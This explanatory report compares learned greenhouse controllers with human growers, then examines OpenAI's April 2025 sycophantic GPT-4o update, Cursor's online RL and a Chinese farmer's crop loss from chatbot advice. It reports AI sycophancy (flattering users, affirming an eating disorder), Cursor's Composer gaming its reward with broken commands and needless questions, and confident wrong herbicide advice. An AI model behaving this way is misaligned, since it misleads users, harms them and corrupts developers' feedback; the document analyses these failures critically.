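### Growers, a digital twin and a learned controller

Dieleman, Petropoulou and colleagues (2025), in *AGROS*, describe a trial in three identical greenhouse compartments of 96 m². Staff planted cucumbers in all three on 11 January 2023 and picked the last ones on 11 May. Each compartment had a different controller, but all three controllers were meant to maximise net profit, which was the value of the cucumbers minus the cost of heat, electricity and CO₂.

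A staff member ran one compartment on the advice of cultivation and irrigation experts, who had written a plan beforehand. A digital twin of the greenhouse and its crop ran the second. Every day it compared possible strategies and chose the one with the best predicted result. A reinforcement-learning controller ran the third, using a policy learned from millions of simulated attempts.

For the first three weeks, the learned controller's compartment copied the growers' settings. The controller took over once the first fruits had set, and then controlled heating, lighting, CO₂ and screens. It never controlled irrigation or pruning (removing some young fruits so that the plant can feed the rest), because its developers had not trained it to. Dieleman and colleagues consider the first six weeks crucial for a cucumber crop, and think that even the growers should have adjusted their settings more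 often during that time. Using the growers' settings for the first half of this period reduced the risk to the crop, but it also means that the growers deserve some of the credit for the harvest.

| | Growers | Digital twin | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled irrigation and pruning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spending on heat, electricity and CO₂ | Highest | Lowest | In between |
| Cucumbers per mole of light | 24.5 g | 20.1 g | 22.2 g |
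| Net profit | Highest | Lowest | In between |

Light-use efficiency is the weight of crop produced per mole of light, where a mole is a fixed, very large number of light particles. The growers harvested 119.5 cucumbers per square metre, 27% more than the 94 they had planned, mainly because they left more fruit on the plants in the last five or six weeks. Both other compartments produced fewer cucumbers. If the learned controller's crop received as much light as the growers' crop, its light-use efficiency implies a harvest of about 108 per square metre. The digital twin used less lamp light, so its harvest was probably below 98.

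Lighting was by far the largest cost. *Autonomous greenhouse climate and crop control in high wire cucumber*, a presentation on the trial by Dieleman, Elings and colleagues, calculates that at the very high energy prices of late 2022, a mole of lamp light cost 4.4 cents at peak hours and 3.3 cents at other times. A mole of light produces cucumbers worth 4.3 cents if the crop yields 25 g per mole, and 3.6 cents if it yields 21 g. The growers expected the higher yield and kept the lamps on at peak hours, because the loss was tiny. The digital twin predicted the lower yield and halved the lamps' output.

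The learned controller had trained in a simulator where crops used light very efficiently, so it chose about as much light as the growers did. Its real crop yielded 22.2 g per mole of light. At peak hours, each mole cost 4.4 cents and, if extra light was as productive as the average, returned 3.8 cents. The controller couldn't correct this error because it received measurements of the weather and the indoor climate, but not of the plants.

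### One compartment per method

It is unclear why the growers' crop made better use of light. Dieleman and colleagues point out that temperatures varied more from day to day under both automatic controllers, which may have held the plants back. Differences in pruning may also have contributed. A preset pruning plan limited the harvest in the learned controller's compartment, so the controller's climate settings might have supported more fruit.

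The growers' lead could also be partly luck. Two identical compartments with the same settings would still give somewhat different harvests, and a trial with one compartment per method can't measure how large that difference is. If all three methods were equally good, the growers would still come first one time in three. More plants in each compartment wouldn't help, because they would all share the same sensors, heaters and draughts. The trial shows that a controller trained in simulation can keep a cucumber crop productive for more than three months, but not whether it is better than the digital twin or worse than experienced growers.

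In an earlier trial in north-eastern China, *iGrow* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2022) compared seven tomato greenhouses run by an algorithm with two run by experts, from March to July 2020. The algorithm's greenhouses produced 10% more tomatoes and earned 93% more, about €2,890 each compared with €1,500. All seven earned more than either of the experts' greenhouses, which would happen by chance only one time in 36.

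However, that result is not evidence for reinforcement learning, because Cao and colleagues used a genetic algorithm in the real greenhouses. This algorithm repeatedly varies and combines the best plans for a whole season, and in their simulator it earned far more than reinforcement learning did. They suggest that reinforcement learning gave too little weight to profits months away. They also refitted their simulator to new measurements during the season, so the plan could change when the crop did not grow as predicted.

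### Six algorithms and one tomato crop

The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge is an international competition in which algorithms run real greenhouses. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on the fourth edition, held in autumn 2024. Five teams and the organisers each supplied an algorithm for one 96 m² compartment. They had a simulator and data from one earlier crop, but could not practise on a full crop of their own. The teams did not have to reveal how their algorithms worked, so the results don't show how much each one relied on simulation or whether it used reinforcement learning.

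This handover was gradual too. The teams could test their controls from 15 August, and the plants arrived on 3 September. The teams could change their algorithms until 15 September. After that they could only watch a public dashboard and ask the organisers to overrule an algorithm. The organisers agreed only if the whole crop was at risk or if something outside the team's control had affected it. Each team that intervened lost €0.10 per pot in the competition. The profits below don't include this penalty.

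| Algorithm | Profit per m² per day | Average plants per m² | Days to harvest | What people overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAS | €0.34 | 39.7 | 70 | Nothing |
| MuGrow | €0.18 | 33.1 | 70 | Nothing |
| Trigger | €0.13 | 33.4 | 80 | Irrigation and harvest date |
| Reference (the organisers) | €0.13 | 25.3 | 74 | Nothing |
| Agrifusion | €0.12 | 25.0 | 78 | Nothing |
| Tomatonuts | €0.04 | 23.0 | 80 | Harvest date |

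IDEAS won mainly by keeping its plants close together until late October. Extrapolated from this one autumn crop, its harvest would come to 45 kg per square metre a year, compared with about 30 kg for ordinary greenhouse cherry tomatoes. The crowded plants grew thin stems and became so entangled that staff had trouble moving them apart. The scoring formula did not count this extra work, so avoiding it would not have raised the algorithm's score.

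Trigger's crop came closest to failing. Its algorithm decided when to water by weighing some of the pots, which get lighter as they dry. But the reading also depends on how many pots are on the scale, and that number was supposed to change whenever staff spaced the plants further apart. Although the team had given instructions for this, the algorithm misinterpreted the readings and stopped watering, and people had to step in to save the crop.

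All six algorithms had fallbacks for missing data, and these worked. Connections failed several times, but the algorithms had already sent settings for the next few days to the climate computer, much as Oralytics stored schedules of messages on participants' phones. None of the software crashed in more than two months. The fallbacks didn't catch Trigger's fault because the scale was still sending data. A rule that gave every pot a minimum amount of water each day, regardless of the scale's reading, would probably have kept the plants alive until someone found the cause.

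Near the end, two teams also manually moved their harvests to earlier dates. Trigger argued that its image software was misreading the shades of red in its camera's pictures. Tomatonuts feared that whiteflies would damage the fruit and harvested about ten days earlier than its algorithm had scheduled. The organisers' pest experts did not consider the whiteflies a serious risk, but the organisers allowed the change because the algorithm received no information about pests.

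All six crops made a profit, but one did so only because people rescued it. With so few crops, the true share that need such a rescue could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 60%.

### When it pays to harvest late

Maree and colleagues estimated from fruit samples that every crop would have earned the most if staff had harvested it 5 to 11 days sooner, including the two with earlier, manually set harvest dates. Harvesting on the best date would have raised IDEAS's profit by 17% and MuGrow's by 50%.

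The scoring formula gave the teams a reason to delay harvesting. If less than a third of the fruit was red at harvest, the whole crop counted as unsellable. With IDEAS's costs, failing that test would have turned a profit of €0.34 per square metre per day into a loss of about €0.67. Harvesting late cost IDEAS only €0.06. A team that couldn't tell how ripe its crop was would do better to wait if the earlier date had more than about a 6% chance of failing the test.

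A similar calculation applies whenever being early and being late have different costs. An extra day's wait saves money if the crop is not ready and wastes money if it is. The two balance on the day when

chance that the crop is ready = cost of a day early / (cost of a day early + cost of a day late)

Suppose a controller estimates that the crop will be ready on day 60, with a standard deviation of 5 days, and suppose each day early costs four times as much as each day late. The controller should wait until the probability that the crop is ready reaches 80%, which happens on day 64. If a better camera halved the standard deviation, the controller could harvest on day 62. If early and late days cost the same, day 60 would be best regardless of the uncertainty.

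Maree and colleagues don't know whether any team delayed harvest on purpose. They think ripeness was also hard to judge, because a camera above dense plants shows little of the lower fruit. Both explanations could be true, because there is more reason to wait when ripeness is uncertain. But more than three quarters of the fruit in every compartment was red at harvest, so at least some of the waiting was probably unnecessary.

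### The gap between simulator and greenhouse

A simulator can prepare a controller only for the problems it includes. The crop and climate models behind Wageningen's digital twin don't describe pests, diseases, nutrients or product quality in detail. In both trials people handled pest control, and the comparisons left it out. A controller trained in such a simulator might learn to save heat by keeping the air humid, because the simulated plants never get fungal diseases.

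Real greenhouses also have faulty sensors. In the cucumber trial, staff measured the plants by hand, and a person entered the share of irrigation water that drained away, so that a broken sensor couldn't ruin the crop. This was sensible, but we can learn little from the trial about how the digital twin would cope with bad crop data. In the tomato challenge, teams could install extra sensors but made little use of them. They didn't know how reliable the sensors were, or what to do when, for example, a camera detected signs of stress in the leaves.

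Slow growth makes errors harder to find. Liu, Choi and Liu (2025), in *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control*, note that a decision about heating may affect the yield only days or months later, and that some damage to crops is irreversible. A controller trained in a faulty simulator may therefore repeat the same mistake all season before a poor harvest reveals the fault.

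Researchers can measure part of the gap from old records. In *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*, Bie, Xu and Wang (2026) used data from the cherry tomato crops that teams grew in the second Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge. They fed the recorded weather and control settings into a simulator called GreenLight and compared its predictions with the recorded indoor climate. They then adjusted 12 of its parameters, such as air leakage and lamp capacity, to fit the data. On periods held back for testing, this reduced the typical error by an average of 563 parts per million (ppm) for CO₂, 4.3 percentage points for relative humidity and 0.18 °C for temperature.

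The CO₂ average is misleading because one greenhouse accounts for most of it and is counted twice. The error fell by 1,759 ppm in that greenhouse and by 63 to 113 ppm in the other three. The temperature error in that greenhouse rose by 0.83 °C. Each test period lasted only about a day and a half. Still, the result shows how wrong an unadjusted simulator can be. Greenhouse controllers often aim for CO₂ levels between about 500 and 1,600 ppm, so an error of more than 1,700 ppm is larger than that whole range. Bie and colleagues trained new policies in the adjusted simulator but did not test them in a real greenhouse.

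### Growers' advice and limits on the climate

Growers might notice mistakes that a simulator's reward does not penalize. In *Grower-in-the-Loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Climate Control* (2025), Xiao, Lan and colleagues tested ways for a controller to use growers' advice during training. They simulated both the lettuce greenhouse and the growers, whose advice was deliberately imperfect because it aimed for the fastest growth at that moment regardless of cost. A controller trained only on the simulated growers' approval earned 63% less than one trained on profit.

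| How the advice enters training | Change in simulated profit |
|---|---|
| Blended with the controller's own choice, with precise advice | +8.4% |
| Sometimes replaces the controller's choice with the action growers would rate highest | +6.8% |
| Blended with the controller's own choice, with advice limited to acceptable ranges | +3.1% |
| Added to the reward | −9.4% |

The method blends the controller's preferences with the grower's by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose the controller has a 60% chance of raising the temperature target, a 30% chance of keeping it and a 10% chance of lowering it, while the grower's probabilities are 10%, 30% and 60%. The products are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06. After these are rescaled so they add up to 100%, the blend keeps the target 43% of the time, raises it 29% of the time and lowers it 29% of the time. In the best version, the controller used the blend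 for one in five decisions at first, and this share fell to zero before training ended.

Advice that only influences which actions the controller tries can do only limited harm, because the reward is still profit and the results can show that the advice was wrong. Adding the advice to the reward changes the controller's goal, so it learns to follow advice from growers who ignore costs. Cursor's coding agent also had this wrong-reward problem.

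The gains are probably somewhat too high, since Xiao and colleagues used the same tests to choose how much weight to give the advice and to measure the gains. Real growers would also be able to give much less advice. The simulated ones gave it at each of about 400,000 training steps, and a person who took ten seconds per answer would need 46 days without a break. Xiao and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the growers so that they could answer less often. They report how well this network predicted the advice when the growers gave fewer answers, but not how much profit the controller made in that case.

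Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead used constrained reinforcement learning, with a limit on how far and how long, in total, temperature, humidity and CO₂ could be outside their permitted ranges. Training raises the penalty for violations while the controller exceeds this limit and lowers the penalty once the controller stays within it. In a simulated 40-day lettuce crop, violations fell by 18.65% compared with a controller that had a fixed penalty. Profit rose by 2.91%, but this is less than the variation between runs. The constraint alone lowered profit by 6.3%, and the controller made up this loss only when it also had a different type of neural network and information about the time of day.

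With the weights in this study, eight hours at 0 °C, ten degrees below the permitted minimum, would use at most 0.48 out of a budget of 0.7. To rule out such a night, a grower would need a separate temperature limit that applies at every moment.

Both studies trained and tested their controllers in the same simulator, so neither can show that its method narrows the gap between simulation and a real greenhouse. Liu, Fan and colleagues gave their controller perfect weather forecasts for the next six hours. They varied the simulator's parameters at random, but by no more than 2.5%, and they drew new values every half-hour, so the errors would mostly cancel out over a season, whereas a real modelling error persists. Over the whole crop in the cucumber trial, light-use efficiency was 18% lower in the digital twin's compartment than in the growers'.

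According to *AGROS II*, Wageningen University & Research repeated the cucumber trial from January to May 2026, with growers, a digital twin and a learned controller each running a greenhouse. A camera system now measures the plants automatically, which could provide the feedback that the first learned controller lacked. The project is also developing "soft sensors", which combine sensor readings with model calculations to detect bad data.

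The growers' role has changed as well. According to *AGROS II takes autonomous growing to the next level* (2026), the university's announcement of the trial, the growers propose actions every two weeks from the sensor data and can then visit the plants to check. When a visit changes their minds, the researchers learn what the sensors are missing. The interim results on the Wageningen University & Research project page cover the cameras and growers' awareness of data, but not yields or profits. Each method again has one compartment, so a small difference in profit would be as hard to interpret as in 2023.

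## A chatbot update trained on users' ratings

In the lettuce simulation, a greenhouse controller earned less after its developers added growers' advice to its reward. In April 2025, OpenAI made a comparable change to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two accounts of the episode.

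In the second and longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In a case described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which here means agreeing with or praising users when a good answer would correct them.

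| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and, late that night, changed its standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

### Why the update passed its checks

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model generally did well on automated tests of personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding. OpenAI's safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In a trial release, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of these checks measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk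 for some time.

The only warning came from the expert testers who talk to each new model before its release. Some thought the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update because the trial users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

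The trial users' approval was poor evidence against the testers' concern, because a model that is too agreeable would also get high ratings. Still, a company that always let vague unease outweigh measurements would hold back some good updates too.

### How ratings can make a model less accurate

Users usually rate an answer immediately, often before they can find out whether it was right. Developers turn many such ratings into a reward that scores new answers. In training, the model writes answers and becomes more likely to write the kind that score highly. If users rate answers that agree with them above answers that correct them, the reward will also score agreement higher.

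Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process mathematically. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another, their formula reduces to

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

where β is the strength of training and the reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting.

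Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 messages. In 800, the user has made no mistake, the chatbot answers correctly, and 70% of users give a thumbs-up. In the other 200, the user is mistaken. These users give a thumbs-up 80% of the time when the chatbot agrees with them and 50% of the time when it corrects them, so the reward gap is 0.3. Before training on ratings, the chatbot agrees with 10% of the mistaken users.

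| Strength of training (β) | Mistaken users it agrees with | Answers with a thumbs-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 66.6% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 33% | 68.0% | 93.4% |
| 10 | 69% | 70.1% | 86.2% |
| 20 | 98% | 71.9% | 80.4% |

At a strength of 10, the approval rate is 3.5 points higher, but the share of wrong answers rises from 2% to almost 14%. The whole gain in approval comes from the chatbot agreeing with 118 more mistaken users.

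OpenAI also used other rewards, and believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.1 higher than agreement, while the ratings score agreement 0.3 higher. If the ratings have 15% of the total weight, the correction still scores higher overall, by 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.04. If they have 30%, agreement scores higher by 0.02. Two changes that each shifted 15% of the weight in this way would therefore look harmless in separate tests but cause sycophancy together. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

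Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models, programs that score answers, on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On 30% to 40% of these questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than corrections. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate answers made sycophancy more common on those questions but less common on the rest. So training on human preferences can also make a model more truthful, if the raters value corrections.

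Whether users prefer agreeable answers seems to depend on who the users are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two answers. Users preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%, and the rest were ties. That gap of about 9 points grew to 23 when the user had made an invalid moral claim. Annotators recruited in five countries for another dataset slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims, by 2 points.

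Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings favour agreement most when people judge answers to their own questions, because they may believe the mistake in the question. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from people in this position. The Chatbot Arena votes are consistent with this explanation, but the datasets also differ in their subjects and instructions.

Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate sample answers, but before any training on preferences, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These results don't rule out OpenAI's explanation, because the three models learned from published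 datasets rather than live ratings. But they suggest that a developer who ignored users' ratings would still need to correct sycophancy.

### What a trial release can detect

In this kind of trial release, often called an A/B test, the company gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their results with those of users who still have the old one. OpenAI compares ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. Such a test is good at detecting common, immediate effects that the company measures, such as slower replies.

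If OpenAI had tested the imaginary chatbot with 10,000 rated answers per version, approval would rarely have differed by more than 1.3 points by chance. The 3.5-point difference would have been clear evidence that users preferred the less accurate version. A larger trial would only have made the company more confident in the wrong choice, because the trial did not measure accuracy.

Measuring how often users return would not have helped much either. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to a chatbot about personal conflicts. They rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the version later published in *Science* found that a single sycophantic conversation made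 people up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Some of that harm falls on friends or partners who don't rate the chatbot.

WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026) reports that the researchers also tried giving the same advice in a more neutral tone, and it made no difference. This may help explain why OpenAI's testers missed the problem. They noticed the new tone, but a model can encourage a bad decision in any tone.

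A small trial is also likely to miss rare harms. Suppose the new version seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. A one-week trial with 50,000 users has a 61% chance of including no such case, and even if one occurs, the company may never hear of it. At the same rate, the new version would seriously harm 5,000 people a week among 500 million users.

Slow effects are even harder to detect. A user may give a thumbs-up when the chatbot encourages them to quit a job, then regret quitting months later. Researchers also know little about such effects, since the *Science* study covered only brief interactions, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

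A direct test for sycophancy would have taken far fewer resources than a trial release and put no real users at risk. A developer could send both versions of the imaginary chatbot 200 messages from mistaken users and count how often each agrees. The old version would agree about 20 times and the new one about 138 times. But developers can only write such a test for a fault they have already thought of.

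### The rollback and OpenAI's promises

OpenAI learned of the fault within three days of the full release, partly from users' feedback. It had moved from a small trial to all users in about a day, so staged deployment gave little protection. If it had held the release at 5% of users, about 25 million people a week would still have had the new model, probably enough for complaints to accumulate while the other 95% kept the old version.

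OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, because it could do so without retraining the model. It could then roll back the update because it still had the previous version. The rollback couldn't undo any decisions that people had already made on the model's advice.

OpenAI then promised several changes to its process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even if trial users like the model.
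- Tests before release will measure sycophancy, and the judgement of expert testers will count for more.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- The company will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.
- Training will give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The first two address the failure most directly. The last is harder to carry out, because long-term satisfaction takes time to measure and a user may stay satisfied with a chatbot that gives bad advice. OpenAI also promised more personalisation, which may increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile before a question made 14 models agree inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often. OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

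### Sycophancy in later models

Newer models are less sycophantic in some ways but not in others. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 published tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when users challenged them, but they had become more likely to match their praise to the user's preferences.

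One likely reason is that developers can easily check whether a model has abandoned a correct answer, but there is no answer key for praise or personal advice. The 11 models in the *Science* study, including GPT-5, endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of cases where members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. In *ELEPHANT*, a related set of tests, models were given each side of a moral conflict in turn, and in 48% of cases they told both people that they were not wrong.

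Progress can also reverse between versions. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Google's Gemini models average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The increase from 2.0 to 2.5 was small but too large to be chance, and 3.0 was no better than 2.0. A developer therefore has to repeat the test for every release.

### Faster updates at Cursor

Cursor updates its code-completion model several times a day, so it has to repeat its tests far more often than OpenAI. But it has the advantage that its users can often see quickly whether a suggestion is any good.

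Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. It made 21% fewer suggestions and the acceptance rate was 28% higher, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and dismissed far fewer.

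Acceptance can still be a misleading measure. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code.

Cursor uses a similar measure for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a trial release, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%. Cursor stopped Composer from issuing broken commands to game the reward by counting those commands as failures. When monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, Cursor discovered that it was asking needless questions and changed the reward.

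Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users than in a simulator, because real users are trying to get something done and notice when it fails. This is convincing for missing edits, but ChatGPT's users gave high ratings to the fault itself. Programmers can miss faults too. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but an edit with a hidden security flaw may stay in the code for months and count as a success in the meantime.

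## A sesame field lost to a chatbot's advice

A chatbot can give harmful advice without any faulty update. In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer surnamed Wu, in the Chinese city of Chuzhou, asked an AI app how to get rid of weeds and insects in his sesame. He sprayed the mix it proposed on 150 mu (10 hectares), and the seedlings died within a day. He had followed the app's farming advice for about a year and been happy with it.

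### The case in the Chinese reports

新快报's *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) reprints a report by the Chinese outlet Litchi News, which interviewed Wu and read his conversation with the app. Wu asked the app about everything, including when to spray and fertilise. He doubted the answers at first but gradually came to follow them completely. On 10 July the app gave him a full plan for treating a hundred mu of sesame by drone, with two herbicides and two insecticides.

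English-language accounts often get the names of these chemicals wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* relied on a machine translation of a Taiwanese report, and TechSpot then mistook one of the invented names for flufenacet, a different herbicide.

| Chemical in the Chinese report | What it kills | Name in Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Haloxyfop-P-methyl | Grasses | "flupyrimethalin" |
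| Fomesafen | Broadleaf weeds | "flusulfasulfaether" |
| Thiamethoxam | Insects | "thiamethoxazine" |
| Emamectin benzoate | Insects | "methyl salt" |

Sesame is itself a broadleaf plant. A local pesticide shop told Litchi News that fomesafen is a soybean herbicide and must not be sprayed on sesame. A farm technician added that growers can use it in some other crops, but only by aiming it at the weeds. In Wu's field, both the weeds and the sesame died, the sesame faster. When he asked the app what had gone wrong, it identified fomesafen as the cause.

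Several details remain uncertain. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) identifies the app as Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, but according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*, nobody has publicly confirmed the product. The earliest reports don't include the usual figure for the loss, 150,000 yuan (about $22,000), which appears as an estimate about a week later in IT之家's *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). The reports don't give the doses, so an overly strong mix may have worsened the damage. The claim that the app's earlier advice was good rests on Wu's opinion.

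The app's customer service told Litchi News that the app had no knowledge base of its own and combined public information from the internet. Staff promised to look for the source of the error and record Wu's loss. IBTimes UK's *China Farmer Reportedly Loses Nearly 25 Acres of Sesame* adds that the company advised farmers to consult local experts, a statement that does not appear in the Litchi News report.

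### Why language models guess

The app was answering a hard question. 刘, 赵 and colleagues (2024), in *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议*, surveyed China's main sesame regions and found 86 species of weed but only 15 herbicides in use. Broadleaf weeds were difficult to control everywhere, partly because far too few herbicides are suitable for sesame. The best answer may have been that no product sprayed from a drone could safely kill Wu's broadleaf weeds. The app may instead have adapted a recipe for soybeans, where haloxyfop and fomesafen would control both grasses and broadleaf weeds, but nobody has published the source of its advice.

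*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model gives a confident wrong answer when it could admit that it doesn't know. Part of the reason is that the model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. This works well for spelling and grammar, which follow patterns, unlike people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong right after this training. Whether a particular herbicide is safe on a minor crop is a similar fact, because its effects on other crops are only a partial guide.

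Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. A developer who trains or selects models for high scores on such tests will therefore get models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

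p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −6 | −1 | 0.5 |

The right confidence threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose a good weedkiller would have earned Wu an extra 100 yuan per mu, and a bad one would destroy his whole crop, worth 1,000 yuan per mu. A wrong answer loses ten times what a right one gains. Solving t/(1 − t) = 10 gives a threshold t of 91%, so an app that is 80% sure should not recommend the product. A 50% threshold would be enough for a question about the best week to fertilise, where a wrong answer might lose no more than a right one gains.

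An example that OpenAI published alongside the paper shows how much the scoring matters. On a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong. Under the usual scoring, the older model scores two points higher, although it made almost three times as many errors. If one point were deducted for each error, the scores per 100 questions would be −51 for the older model and −4 for the newer one.

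Leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess on questions they can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. At these rates, on 20 questions beyond each model's knowledge, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 12 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon about one. The test questions were not about farming, and the rates can't be applied to Wu's app, whose model is unknown.

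Training on users' ratings could add to the problem, since a farmer may give a thumbs-up to a complete spraying plan before trying it.

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the mistake, because the app named the right chemical once Wu told it that the sesame had died. That question was easier, since it established that something in the mix had done harm and left only four chemicals to choose from. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model generally makes more errors when producing an answer than when judging whether a given answer is valid. A developer could therefore have the app check every chemical in a plan against the crop before showing the plan. The check would take very little computation, though the same model might repeat its mistake.

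### How a good record misled

Wu's trust grew because the app kept giving him answers that seemed sound. If he had received 50 answers, all sound, the app's true error rate could still have been nearly 6%. Many users of a fairly unreliable app will see no errors in that many answers. Suppose 1,000 farmers each ask 50 questions of an app that is wrong 2% of the time. About 364 of them will get no wrong answers and will have good reason to feel confident, but about seven of those 364 will get a wrong answer to their next question.

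The calculation also assumes that the new question is like the old ones. If 48 of the 50 answers were about fertiliser and sowing dates and only two were about mixing herbicides, Wu had only two relevant trials. Two correct answers are consistent with an error rate of up to 78%.

Some of the earlier answers may also have been wrong without his noticing. If the app told him to fertilise a week late, he might have harvested 3% less and blamed the weather.

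The style of chatbots' answers adds to this confidence. HK01's *豆包對低認知人群有權威性？* reports Doubao's own explanation that its tidy layout and certain tone can make an answer seem authoritative to older people, although the chatbot can't verify its answers.

Whether to check an answer should depend mainly on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose that asking an expert takes time worth 50 yuan and always reveals a mistake. With 150,000 yuan at risk, asking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above one in 3,000. To show that the chance was lower, Wu would have needed about 9,000 sound answers on similar questions, which would take almost five years at five questions a day. With only 500 yuan at risk, he should ask only if the chance of an error is above 10%, and about 30 sound answers are enough to rule that out.

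### What a test strip would have cost

Wu didn't test the mix on a small area first, according to IBTimes UK's *Farmer Follows AI App's Pesticide Advice*. The estimated loss was 1,000 yuan per mu, so a test on one mu would have shown the fault after a day and cost him 1,000 yuan instead of 150,000.

A test strip is a staged deployment on the user's side, and it works even if neither the farmer nor the app knows what is wrong with the mix. Suppose 5% of the app's spraying plans would destroy the crop:

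| What the farmer does | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sprays everything at once | 0.05 × 150,000 yuan | 7,500 yuan |
| Tests one mu first, and the test always shows the fault | 0.05 × 1,000 yuan | 50 yuan |
| Tests one mu first, and the test shows nine faults in ten | 0.05 × (0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 150,000) yuan | 795 yuan |

In the last case, almost all the remaining loss comes from faults the strip misses, so a larger strip would help only if it caught more of them.

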